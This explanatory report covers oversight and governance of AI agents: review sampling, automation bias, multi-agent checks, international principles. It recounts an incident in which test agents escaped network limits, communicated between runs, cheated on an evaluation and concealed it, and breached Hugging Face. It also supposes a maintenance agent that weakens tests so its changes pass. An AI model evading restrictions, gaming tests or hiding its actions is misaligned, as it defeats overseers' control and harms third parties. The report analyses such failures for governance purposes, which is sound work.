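The invoicing program, like most software, relies on open-source libraries that anyone may use and change for free. Volunteers maintain many of them, and the Cyber Resilience Act does not treat people as manufacturers just because they publish or contribute to open-source code without making money from it. The Act creates a category with lighter obligations, the "open-source software steward", for organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and meet some reporting duties, but they can't be fined for violating the Act.

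Most of the responsibility falls on companies that put open-source code into products they sell. A manufacturer must take due care when choosing a library. If it finds a vulnerability in the library, it must tell whoever maintains it, fix the problem in its own product and share any fix it has written. The Product Liability Directive treats free components in much the same way. This arrangement is sensible because the firm earns money from the product and a volunteer maintainer doesn't. But it doesn't protect someone who downloads a free program directly from a volunteer and uses it at home.

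Agents can produce merge requests and security reports far faster than a volunteer maintainer can read them. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) cites research that describes agent-written code as a practical burden for the people who have to integrate it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data transfer tool curl, ended its payments for security reports in January 2026 after it received many poor AI-written ones. A maintainer who lets an agent handle these requests and reports may keep a project going, but the companies that depend on it may then rely on code that no person has reviewed.

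If a software library's maintainer disappears, each company that uses it can now use an AI agent to repair its own copy. This helps a manufacturer meet its duty to correct vulnerabilities, and many small firms couldn't have afforded such repairs a few years ago. But if 300 firms do this, there will be 300 slightly different versions, and a correction written for one may not work in the others. Manufacturers also have a duty to share their corrections, but an abandoned library has no maintainer to receive them. A foundation or public fund that took over abandoned libraries would give the firms one version to check, though someone would have to pay people who understand the code.

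## Can people still supervise systems that act this often and this fast?

An engineer at the invoicing firm can read and explain a handful of changes a day. If agents submit a thousand, the firm has to decide which ones a person will review and how to protect customers from faults in the rest. A supermarket whose agent changes several thousand prices in a morning faces the same choice. Laws and official guidance call for human oversight of such systems, but the term covers several arrangements, some of which work much better than others at high speed.

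### Approving, watching and setting limits

Under prior approval, the system proposes an action and waits for a person to accept it, as the supermarket's agent does with large orders. This lets the person stop individual mistakes before they happen, but the system can act only as fast as the person can review its proposals.

Under monitoring, the system acts while a person watches and can stop it. Engineers often call approval "human in the loop" and monitoring "human on the loop". Australia's Digital Transformation Agency accepts either for government bodies that use agents, as long as people can intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. The weakness of monitoring is delay:

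actions before the stop = actions per minute × minutes to notice, decide and stop

If a shop's faulty pricing agent changes 50 prices a minute and the manager needs 20 minutes to stop it, 1,000 prices will be wrong. The shop can correct the labels, but it can't recover the money it lost on items it has already sold too cheaply.

The third arrangement is to set limits in advance and have other software enforce them. Examples include the supermarket's rule that no price may move by more than 10% a day and the automatic blocks used by trading firms. Such limits work as fast as the agent does, without the fatigue that affects human supervisors. But they stop only what someone thought to forbid, so an agent that wrongly cut every price by 9% would stay within the supermarket's rule.

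### What the rules and guidance ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, and not before December 2027. It requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that they may come to rely on it too much
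- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The provider can build these measures into the system or leave some of them to the deployer. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 14 doesn't otherwise require a person to approve each action. It also sets no minimum time for a review and no maximum workload, so a company could give a well-trained overseer far too much work.

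Singapore's guidance for companies is more practical. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement of the January 2026 launch, sets out the guidance's four dimensions. Companies should assess and limit risks before they start, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and give users the information and training to use agents responsibly. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), followed in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale.

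In its framework, IMDA therefore asks companies to choose checkpoints where an agent must wait for approval. These include high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions such as payments, and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may add their own checkpoints. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear, and companies can require the approver of a high-risk action to write down a reason. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it. IMDA also prefers software-enforced limits to prompt instructions, which an agent may fail to follow.

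The most cautious advice comes from joint guidance published in May by six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It recommends all three arrangements: live monitoring with the ability to interrupt, mandatory approval for decisions, and explicit bounds on what an agent may plan and do. It also recommends that people audit the work afterwards and be able to reverse it. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the agencies want human approval for any action where an error could do serious harm, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records.

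The agencies acknowledge that agents can act faster than people can monitor them, and that their logs can be so long and repetitive that important signals are hard to find. Logs can also be misleading. In one of the agencies' examples, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then approves payments under the agent's trusted identity. The records look legitimate, so nobody investigates for some time.

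Taken literally, the advice to limit agents to low-risk tasks would rule out many current uses, such as placing large orders or maintaining security software. The Singaporean approach fits what companies already do more easily, but it relies on them to classify their own risks honestly.

### A thousand changes a day

Suppose the invoicing firm has grown, and its agents now make 1,000 changes a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take 83 hours, which would fill an eight-hour day for more than ten people. The firm has one reviewer to spare, who checks a random tenth of the changes in just over eight hours.

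Suppose also that 20 of the 1,000 changes are faulty and that the reviewer catches 60% of the faults in the changes they read. Each faulty change has a 10% chance of being in the sample, and so a 6% chance of getting caught. The chance that the reviewer catches none of the 20 is:

(1 − 0.1 × 0.6)²⁰ = 0.94²⁰ ≈ 0.29

On 29% of days, the reviewer finds no faulty changes. On an average day, the reviewer catches 1.2 faulty changes and almost 19 reach customers. The table compares this with other ways to organise the work. The catch rate for skimming and the share of faults in the riskiest tenth are invented.

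| Method | Hours | Faulty changes caught, on average | Chance of catching none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every change for five minutes | 83 | 12 | Almost zero |
| Read a random tenth for five minutes each | 8.3 | 1.2 | 29% |
| Skim every change for 30 seconds, catching 10% of faults | 8.3 | 2 | 12% |
| Read the riskiest tenth, which contains half the faults | 8.3 | 6 | 0.01% |

Skimming every change beats the random sample if it catches more than 6% of the faults. But the sample also lets the firm estimate how many faults it is missing. If the reviewer finds one faulty change in a sample of 100 and normally catches 60%, there are probably about 17 in every 1,000, although a single day's sample gives only a rough idea. Reviewing the riskiest changes catches the most faults, provided the firm can tell which ones they are. Adding a few random ones would be sensible, since otherwise nobody would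 discover that changes classed as safe were faulty.

Dayos, a business software company in Singapore, uses a version of this method for its internal IT requests, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. It scored each type of request by how much harm an error would do, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An AI agent resolves the simplest 60%, such as password resets, by proposing a solution to the employee who asked. A reviewer audits a selection of these every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the repair. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

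At five minutes per approval, 1,000 such requests would need 25 hours of review instead of 83, though people would also have to handle 100 requests themselves. Dayos reports that the system cut its licensing costs by $121,000 a year. The case study shows that this division of work is practical, but not how safe it is, because it gives no error rates.

### Why reviewers miss things

The assumption that reviewers catch 60% of faults is probably optimistic when the agent is usually right. People can come to trust a system too much because it has worked well before, which MDDI calls automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), people monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Those with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed more of the events it failed to point out than people who had no aid. Some also followed the aid's advice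 when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

Experience makes people less likely to accept an automated system's mistakes, but it doesn't fully protect them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced ones, accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%. The radiologists were examining one scan at a time in an experiment. Approving a hundred requests from an agent in an afternoon is a very different task, but it seems more likely to encourage inattention.

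Users of coding agents become less likely to approve each step as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving actions to monitoring them, which may be reasonable for a programmer who is watching the screen. The figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments, or how many harmful actions they missed.

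Better design can reduce the number of approval requests. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, reads files without asking but needs permission to edit them, and it explains complicated commands in plain language. A developer can approve a type of command once for a whole project, but a suspicious variation triggers a new request.

IMDA suggests that companies track how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions and how long they take to decide. Very few rejections, or very quick decisions, may mean that reviewers are approving everything automatically. But a low rejection rate is hard to interpret, because the firm doesn't know how many changes are faulty. If 20 of 1,000 changes are faulty, a perfect reviewer rejects 2%, one who catches 60% of the faults rejects 1.2%, and one who pays no attention rejects none.

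The firm could get a clearer answer by planting faults in a copy of the software that customers never receive and counting how many the reviewer finds. Airports test luggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures. This method measures whether reviewers notice problems, whereas the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI laboratories would test whether people understand the work.

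### Can agents supervise each other?

If people are too slow to check an AI agent's work, another agent could check it instead. The six agencies recommend that several AI agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve actions with high stakes.

A second agent helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses. If two agents each miss 40% of faults independently, 16% get past both, but if they run on the same model and miss exactly the same faults, 40% still get through. The artificial chief executive in Anthropic's shop experiment had this weakness.

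Teams of agents can also suffer from diffusion of responsibility, as human committees do. Srinivasan and colleagues (November 2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied software and consulting tasks on which teams behaved less safely than a single agent. Much of the difference came from this diffusion. Agents in a team did less checking and were more likely to ignore a problem or pass it on. Letting the agents discuss the work in a group chat or criticise each other's output didn't reliably help. Making one agent the safety lead did help, as did having the coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the team.

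A company that wants several agents to approve a payment should have one of them look for reasons to refuse it, preferably one that runs on a different model from the others. A person still needs to decide what that agent should look for and check whether it ever refuses a payment.

AI monitoring can help even when it doesn't make the final decision. After agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company said its own AI had been integral to detecting and investigating the attack, Scientific American reports. An AI monitor that reads every log can alert people to the few entries that matter, which partly addresses the agencies' complaint about unreadable logs.

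### What organisations say they do

The best recent comparison of company practice comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, in which organisations publish reports on how they follow an international code of conduct for advanced AI. OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (December 2026) analyses the first reports under a new version of the questionnaire, which asks about agents directly. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents:

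| What the organisation reports | Number of the 26 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specific practices to identify risks from agents | 20 | 77% |
| How it handles agents in risk management over their lifecycle | 16 | 62% |
| Assessing the whole system, including tools, data, memory and connections | 8 | 31% |

The last row matters most for oversight, because a company can't set sensible limits on an agent without knowing what it can reach. Finding that out doesn't require a large compliance department. One very small firm reported examining each AI tool's connections and "what it could do without human action".

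These organisations volunteered to report, so they probably take the subject more seriously than most. They also describe their own practices and may not mention everything they do. The reports are better evidence of what companies consider worth doing than of whether it works. The most informative case about whether it works is one in which a company's own monitoring raised the alarm.

### The breach at Hugging Face

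*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which summarizes a brief by the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks between May and July 2026. The agents got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and cheated in an evaluation and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No person directed the individual steps. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

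People at OpenAI had several opportunities to intervene. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, reconstruct the sequence from the company's own disclosures:

| Date | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Staff saw an agent using the internet in ways the rules forbade | It didn't shut anything down |
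| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | Staff advised that the evaluation needn't stop |
| 5–7 July | Another alert revealed that agents had administrator access to an internal system | It made partial repairs, then resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | About 700 agents took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face | None yet |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the breach | None yet |
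| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved | It began to stop them only on 23 July |
| 29 July | OpenAI found a last version of a model still running | It had stopped training and running the models on 25 July |

Staff therefore had 45 days between the first warning and the intrusion. The monitoring was imperfect, but it detected the problem, and people with the authority to stop the tests decided to continue. Nguyen and colleagues want regulators to hold the company responsible, so they have a reason to emphasise its decisions, but the dates are hard to explain away. They also consider it significant that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. Oversight depends on people being able to raise an alarm and managers being willing to act on it.

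Stopping the agents was slow too. Nine days after OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved, it found the last one still running. Article 14 requires a stop procedure for high-risk systems, but this is of limited use to a company that doesn't know all the systems it has running. The six agencies recommend keeping a register of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are active, and denying access to any that aren't listed.

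### Failing safeguards or failing management?

In its brief, published on 21 September, the UN panel of 40 independent experts defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. According to the panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, researchers had long warned that three conditions could lead to loss of control, all of which were present in this incident: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it.

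The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI draws two lessons in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards aren't keeping up with capabilities. The more serious one is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do. Safeguards designed today might not work against agents that can understand and plan around them. The panel concludes that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". It doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, and it reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity without recommending any.

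Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that this account makes a familiar failure look like a new kind of danger. They argue that the system did what its developers had built it to do. In their view, harmful shortcuts were the logical result because the developers gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced their rules weakly. They also criticise the panel for writing as if the agents' messages revealed human motives such as self-sacrifice. They would rely on holding companies liable for the harm. The panel had already said that liability raises hard questions, such as what counts as reasonable care and how to deal with losses too large for one firm to cover.

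Nguyen and colleagues see no evidence that anyone was unable to control these agents, and they note that OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules for some of the work. A security specialist quoted in Newstex's *From simulation to reality* argues that the test environment should have been physically separate from the public internet. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first understood the breach mainly as a security issue, but now attributes it to models that resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

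Most of the disagreement concerns future agents, because the panel itself puts overlooked security first. The critics have the better argument about this incident, since separating the tests from the internet, or stopping them after the second alert, would probably have protected Hugging Face. Staff also overruled their own alarms, so the incident is a poor test of whether well-run safeguards are failing. There is no independent public verdict on how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, because the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, didn't cover that question.

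The critics' explanation is less reassuring about more capable systems. Poor management explains why the agents had the opportunity to break in, but not why they took it. OpenAI's monitors raised alerts because the agents left visible traces. An agent that left fewer might go unnoticed until a customer or another company complained. The six agencies stand between the two camps. They want organisations to manage AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks, but warn that agents may behave differently during tests and that controls designed for people don't always work on agents.

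Isolation also suits a laboratory better than a business. The supermarket can't disconnect its ordering agent from the internet, because the agent has to contact suppliers. What the agent can do may also change while it works. In *When the sandbox won't hold*, Ramesh (2026) quotes Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor, who argues that OpenAI relied too much on one assessment at the start of the test and that each new capability or tool should prompt another. For the supermarket, this would mean reviewing the agent's limits whenever someone connects it to a new payment service or supplier. The supermarket could also decide in advance which alerts will suspend the agent automatically. A manager would then have to justify restarting it, whereas OpenAI's tests kept running unless someone chose to stop them.

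## Which existing international principles apply, and what do they require?

Governments agreed in the OECD AI Principles that people should be able to override, repair or retire an AI system that behaves badly. The Principles are one of five international texts that cover AI systems in general, including those that design algorithms, run part of a business or maintain software. All five are older than most of the agents that now do this work, and they have less legal force than their solemn language suggests.

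### Five texts and their legal force

The oldest is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which contains the AI Principles. Ministers adopted it in May 2019, and a month later G20 leaders welcomed a set of principles drawn from it. A May 2024 revision added the commitment on override, repair and retirement. It also added a reference to uses outside a system's intended purpose, which matters for general-purpose agents. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment, not a legally binding one, and the OECD expects governments that accept it to do their best to carry it out.

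UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, followed in November 2021 with its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which isn't binding either. All 193 countries that were UNESCO members at the time adopted it, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. That is about five times as many countries as belong to the OECD. The Recommendation's ten principles include "human oversight and determination" and "responsibility and accountability".

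The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (October 2023) lists 11 voluntary actions for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. It therefore covers the laboratory whose model runs a supermarket's ordering agent, but not the supermarket. Under the code, developers should pay attention to the risk of models copying themselves or "training other models", and take steps to reduce it, but it contains no recommendation to avoid automated AI research.

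The UN's member states adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. In the passage after *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, they promise to implement the Compact while "respecting national policies and priorities", which lets each government decide how much to do. Its most concrete result for AI is probably the scientific panel that later examined the breach at Hugging Face. The Compact contains little that a company could apply to a particular agent.

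The fifth text, the Framework Convention on AI (Council of Europe, 2024), is the only treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. The Convention requires states to ensure that the development and use of AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

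The Convention doesn't yet have enough ratifications to take effect. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. The EU, which isn't a member of the Council of Europe, ratified the Convention in May 2026. Bosnia and Herzegovina, which is a member, ratified it on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). Late in November, the Council's list for that month showed no others. The Convention therefore needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from members. No EU country has signed individually, so those two will presumably come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. If all three came in December, the Convention would take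 effect on 1 April 2027.

None of the five texts currently creates enforceable duties. Even once the Convention is in force, it will bind states, not companies. Each state must apply its principles to public authorities, but for private companies it can either apply them or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen to apply them, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU has declared that it will apply them through the AI Act. That Act places no new duties on an ordinary pricing agent, so ratification does not change the supermarket's duties.

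The Convention covers only activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, which excludes most routine purchasing decisions. It exempts national defence, and also research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could cause such interference. Much automated AI research inside laboratories would fall under the research exemption.

### What the principles ask for

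Under the OECD Principles, "AI actors" should be accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems, according to their roles. AI actors are the organisations and individuals that play an active part in a system's life, including those that only use it. A system can't be accountable for itself, so Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity would fail here too. The principle applies easily to the delivery company, which wrote the evaluator for its van-loading program and decided to use the result, and to the invoicing firm, which sells what its maintenance agent produces. It is harder to apply to the supermarket's agent, which involves three companies. The OECD encourages them to cooperate on managing risks, but "according to their roles" doesn't determine who pays for a bad order. Contracts and national law determine that, including any version of UNCITRAL's model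 law that a country has enacted.

The OECD says traceability covers "datasets, processes and decisions made during the AI system lifecycle", so that people can analyse a system's outputs and answer questions about them. For algorithm design, this means keeping the evaluator, the test data and a record of the search. For maintenance, it means recording every edit and comparing how the program behaves before and after. For a pricing agent, it means storing the data, instructions and model version behind each price change. If a supermarket's agent makes 5,000 price changes a day and each record takes up two kilobytes, a year of records would take up less than four gigabytes, so limited storage would not justify failing to keep them.

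Analysing those records is harder. They may show that the agent received a weather forecast and a rival's price before it raised the price of charcoal. If the agent also recorded a reason, that reason is itself an output of the model and may not describe what determined the price. An investigator would want to give the same model slightly different data and see what it does, which is impossible if the laboratory has withdrawn the model. The supermarket therefore can't guarantee traceability by itself. The G7 code doesn't fill this gap, because the only decisions it asks developers to make traceable are those "made during system development".

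Robustness means that a system works properly and safely throughout its life, including when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. If it risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour, people should be able to ensure it is "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". These are different tasks. A manager can override a price at once, but can't recall an order that a supplier has accepted. The supermarket can't repair the model inside its agent, since only the laboratory can retrain it, but the supermarket can change the agent's instructions and permissions, which is often enough. An AI-designed algorithm is usually the easiest to override, provided the company has kept the old program working. The company can also retire the system that designed the algorithm and keep using the algorithm.

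Under the Convention, states should also require testing, where appropriate, before an AI system is first used and when it has been "significantly modified". That would cover a maintenance agent whose model the laboratory has replaced. It wouldn't cover the agent's thousand edits to an invoicing program, because that program isn't an AI system. The EU's AI Act has the same gap.

Several of the texts include the idea that people can't hand over their responsibility to a machine. UNESCO treats human oversight and human responsibility as separate principles, and the OECD asks for "capacity for human agency and oversight". The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), a commentary on the Convention, calls for the ability to trace actions and decisions back to "specific individuals or entities". Under that wording, a company can be responsible without naming any individual. The OECD's "capacity"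 is also a weaker requirement than approval, because it is met if a manager could have stopped the agent, even if the manager wasn't watching.

A more useful reading is that one named person should be responsible for each choice that shapes what the system does. Those choices would be the evaluator for an algorithm, the spending and price limits for a business agent, and the release rules for maintained software. A company could appoint these people quickly, but making sure they understand enough to use their authority is much harder, as the studies of approval and automation bias suggest.

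| Principle | Designing algorithms | Taking business decisions | Maintaining software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | The company answers for the evaluator and for using the result. Possible now. | The company answers for the agent's orders and prices. Possible now, though its suppliers' share is often unclear. | The seller answers for every release. Possible now. |
| Traceability | Keep the evaluator, test data and search record. Possible now. | Keep the data, instructions and model version behind each action. Possible now, but the reason for an action may stay unclear. | Record each edit and its effect on the program's behaviour. Possible now, at some cost. |
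| Transparency and explanation | Explain what the search rewarded and which inputs affect a result. Partly possible. | Tell people that they are dealing with an agent, and give the main factors behind a decision. Partly possible. | Tell customers what changed and what the limits are. Possible for new changes, but the reasons for old ones may be lost. |
| Override, repair or retirement | Switch back to the old program. Usually easy. | Withdraw the agent's access. Stopping it is easy, but undoing its actions often isn't. | Take over the work or give it to another agent. Possible only with preparation. |
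| Human responsibility | A person decides what counts as a better program. Possible now. | A person sets the limits and deals with exceptions. Possible now, though the person may miss a lot. | A person can refuse any release. Possible now, but no one can read thousands of changes. |

The two entries that depend most on circumstances are the explanation of an AI-designed algorithm and the retirement of a maintenance agent.

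### Explaining an algorithm that nobody designed

Suppose the delivery company has an AI system design a second program, which assigns rounds to drivers. The program saves a lot of driving but contains a step that no engineer at the company can explain. One driver has had the unpopular late round on 40 of the last 50 days and asks why.

The OECD Principles call for plain information, "where feasible and useful", on the data, factors, processes or logic that led to an output, so that the people affected can understand the output and challenge it. This purpose points to a broad reading that covers the driver's timetable as well as the AI-designed program that produces it. A company that wanted to do the minimum could argue that the program it runs every morning may not count as an AI system, and that the only output covered is the program itself. On that reading, the company would only have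 to explain that the search rewarded programs for reducing total driving time, which is accurate but gives the driver nothing to challenge.

The company can give the driver a better answer without understanding that step. It reruns the program for each of the 40 days, changing one fact about her at a time. When it replaces her recorded delivery speed with the average, 28 of the late rounds go to someone else. Changing the size of her van moves another four, and changing her starting depot moves none. The company can now tell her that her recorded speed is the main reason she gets the late rounds.

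She may reply that the company measured her speed during weeks when a trainee was helping her carry parcels. If the company corrects the figure and the program then gives her only 15 late rounds, she has successfully challenged the result. Companies can already give this kind of explanation for any program they can rerun on stored data. Similarly, the Council of Europe's commentary says that transparency could take the form of a list of the factors a system uses.

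Eight late rounds remain unexplained, because they stayed with her whichever fact the company changed. This can happen when either of two facts is enough to produce the result. If the program gives the late round to anyone who is fast or has a small van, a fast driver with a small van will keep it when the company changes only one of those facts. The company then has to change facts in pairs, which is manageable because 20 facts make 190 pairs. Testing every combination would take 2²⁰ runs, slightly more than a million, for each day's timetable. At one second per run, that is about 12 days of computing.

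None of this explains why the mysterious step saves driving time. The Council of Europe concedes that the precise path to an outcome is often "not readily accessible even to those who design or deploy" an AI system, and treats transparency as a matter of degree. This applies better to a neural network with billions of parameters than to a few hundred lines of code, because an engineer can read the code, delete the step and measure the difference. If deleting it adds only 0.2% more driving, the company could accept the increase and use a program it can explain.

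It could also ask an AI system to explain the step, but it would need a way to check the answer. For example, a person could use the explanation, without running the program, to predict who will get the late round on 100 new days. An explanation that leads to 95 correct predictions is useful even if it leaves something out, but one that leads to only 30 is not, however plausible it sounds.

How far the company should go depends on what is at stake. An odd step in a program that packs parcels matters less than one in a program that decides when people work. If the late rounds went mostly to women, the case could involve discrimination. Once the Convention is in force, states will have to provide remedies for human rights violations that result from AI systems, including giving the people affected enough information to contest a decision that such a system made or substantially informed. The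 company could argue that its program isn't an AI system, but national discrimination law would normally apply either way.

### Retiring an agent that maintains a company's software

At the invoicing firm, an agent has done almost all the maintenance for three years. One of the firm's two engineers finds that since March the agent has been weakening the program's tests so that its own changes pass. It has made 600 changes in that time. The firm decides to retire the agent.

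Stopping the agent takes minutes if the firm knows everything it can reach. The engineers cancel its passwords and keys, its scheduled tasks and the access of any other agents it has started. OpenAI's difficulty in finding its last running model shows why a firm needs to list all of these beforehand. If the agent is stopped after moving 60% of customers' records to a new format, two formats remain in use, and the invoicing program may misread one of them. The agent should therefore do such work in small steps that a person can complete or reverse. The invoicing program keeps running without the agent, unless the firm relied on the agent to restart it after a fault.

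Going back to the March version would remove all 600 changes, including some that closed security holes. This would expose customers to attacks that criminals may already know how to carry out. The engineers therefore have to review the changes, which would take 600 hours at an hour each.

New security faults keep arriving in the meantime, and the law may require the firm to fix them without delay. Say there are four a week, each of which takes a person ten hours to repair. The two engineers work 70 hours a week between them, so the time needed for the review is:

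600 ÷ (70 − 4 × 10) = 20 weeks

If nobody knows the code any more and each repair takes 18 hours, repairs alone take 72 hours a week. The engineers fall behind and never start the review, so the firm can switch the agent off but can't retire it safely.

Most firms in this position would bring in another agent, preferably one that runs on a different laboratory's model. It could examine the 600 changes in a day or two and leave the engineers to read the suspicious ones. The OECD text doesn't rule this out. Its summary of the 2024 revision refers to override, repair and decommissioning "by human interaction", and a person who decides on the replacement and controls the switch arguably provides that. A replacement solves the problem of one bad agent, but the firm would still depend on an agent and so be exposed to any weakness that all current models share or a steep price rise by every provider.

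Preparation makes the biggest difference. The firm could turn the agent off for one week each quarter, about 8% of the year, and time how long its engineers take to make repairs. If the repair time rises from ten hours towards 17, the firm will know while it can still simplify the code or hire someone. It should also store the tests where the agent can't change them, keep copies of the agent's instructions and records, and negotiate a notice period in case the provider withdraws the model.

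Few small firms would do all this voluntarily, because an idle week costs money and the danger seems remote. The OECD asks for such mechanisms only "as appropriate". A tested replacement agent and a reliable backup might be enough for a program with a few hundred customers, but a 20-week retirement would be hard to call safe for software that runs a hospital or a power grid.

### Do such principles change what anyone does?

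The influence of the OECD Principles is clearest in the wording of later texts. The Convention repeats the OECD's definition of an AI system almost exactly, ten months after the OECD revised it. The main difference is that outputs "may" rather than "can" influence an environment. The G7 presents its code as building on the OECD Principles. The EU's AI Act also follows the OECD definition, so the Principles have helped determine which systems the Act covers, although no court can enforce the Principles themselves.

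It is harder to show that the principles caused the laws. The EU has declared that it will implement the Convention through the AI Act, but it passed the Act in June 2024, before the Convention opened for signature. Their drafting overlapped, and the EU would almost certainly have regulated AI without a treaty.

International organisations mostly measure activity. The OECD concluded in 2024 that governments were carrying out its recommendation and that it was a significant reference for national policy, though the OECD was reviewing its own work. UNESCO has helped almost 60 countries assess how ready they are for AI and draft plans, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. These countries make up about three in ten of UNESCO's members, and most are in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean. Plans may lead to laws or to better practice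 in ministries, but the number of plans doesn't show how often this happens.

Company reporting comes closer to measuring conduct. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process* records that 20 organisations from ten countries took part in a trial of reporting under the G7 code in the summer of 2024. By December 2026, 31 organisations had reported under a revised questionnaire. Reporting may improve practice because someone at the company has to find out the answers. To test this, researchers would need to compare companies before and after they began reporting, or with similar companies that never did, but the published counts include neither comparison.

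In its 2023 code, the G7 asked developers to test advanced systems "in secure environments". More than two and a half years later, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The requirement was clear enough, but it wasn't sufficient to prevent the breach. One failure doesn't show that the code has no effect, since nobody counts the breaches that careful testing prevents.

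### Too vague to break?

Critics of such texts argue that nobody can violate them. The OECD's five principles include the qualifier "consistent with the state of the art", or nearly the same words, four times, as well as "as appropriate", "where feasible and useful" and "where technically feasible". If the invoicing firm took 20 weeks to retire its agent, it could argue that this was appropriate for a firm of its size, and the OECD text offers no way to prove otherwise. By contrast, anyone can tell whether a manufacturer has missed the 24-hour reporting deadline in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

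Some of the vagueness comes from diplomacy. *Unpacking Global Digital Compact*, from the Friedrich Naumann Foundation in Germany, describes how the Compact's wording became vaguer with each revision so that all governments could accept it. The Council of Europe says it deliberately wrote the Convention's principles in general terms so that states could apply them flexibly as circumstances change. This approach has some merit, because the OECD wrote most of its principles before agents were in common use and they still apply to agents without much difficulty, whereas a detailed rule from 2019 about chatbots would probably be useless now.

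Someone still has to supply the detail that the principles leave out. In *Governing with agentic AI* (September 2026), the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government warns that agents' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep them safe and trustworthy. Its members are officials from several governments who are still working out what good practice is in their own administrations, so a small software firm can hardly be expected to deduce it from the principles.

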